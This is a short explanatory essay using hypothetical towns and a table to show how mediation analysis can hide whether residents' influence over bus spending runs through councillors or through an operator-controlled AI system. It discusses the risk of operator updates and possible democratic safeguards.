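In the hypothetical towns of Milltown and Harbour, the probability that more bus spending is enacted rises by 0.50 when residents come to want it. In Milltown, most of this total effect goes through councillors, while in Harbour most of it goes through an AI system that an outside company operates. For simplicity, the two routes do not interact, so their effects add up to the total.

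| Situation | Effect of the preference change in Milltown | Effect of the preference change in Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| today, through councillors | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| today, through the AI system | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| today, total | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the AI's operator makes it ignore residents | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| the AI's operator makes it do the opposite of what residents want | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| councillors ignore residents | 0.10 | 0.40 |

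A study that reported only the total effect would find no difference between the towns. If the operator makes the AI ignore residents, Milltown keeps four fifths of its influence and Harbour keeps one fifth. If the operator reverses the AI's response, a wish for more buses makes buses *less* likely in Harbour. Residents who saw only the total effect would have no warning of this, so researchers should report the routes separately.

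But the last row of the table shows the same weakness in reverse. Milltown loses most of its influence if its councillors stop listening, and nobody concludes from this that influence through councillors isn't human. Every route depends on someone. If the operator makes the AI ignore residents with probability q, and the councillors ignore them with probability r, residents can expect a total effect of

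- 0.5 − 0.4r − 0.1q in Milltown
- 0.5 − 0.1r − 0.4q in Harbour

Milltown's advantage is 0.3 × (q − r), which is positive if the operator is more likely than the councillors to stop responding and negative if the operator is less likely to.

There are reasons to expect q to be larger, or at least harder to estimate. Nine councillors rarely all stop listening in the same week. If one of Milltown's nine stopped, and each carried an equal share of the effect, the effect would fall by about 0.04. But an operator can remove the whole AI route with one update, and residents can't vote the operator out. Harbour's councillors may also be less able to step in than the table suggests. If they have left the budget to the AI system for years, they may no longer know how to write one.

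None of these reasons depends on the AI being a machine. Harbour could run its own copy of the system, keep the old version, publish its instructions and let an elected committee approve every update. The routes would still carry 0.10 and 0.40, so a mediation analysis would give the same result. But q would depend largely on people whom residents can remove from office.
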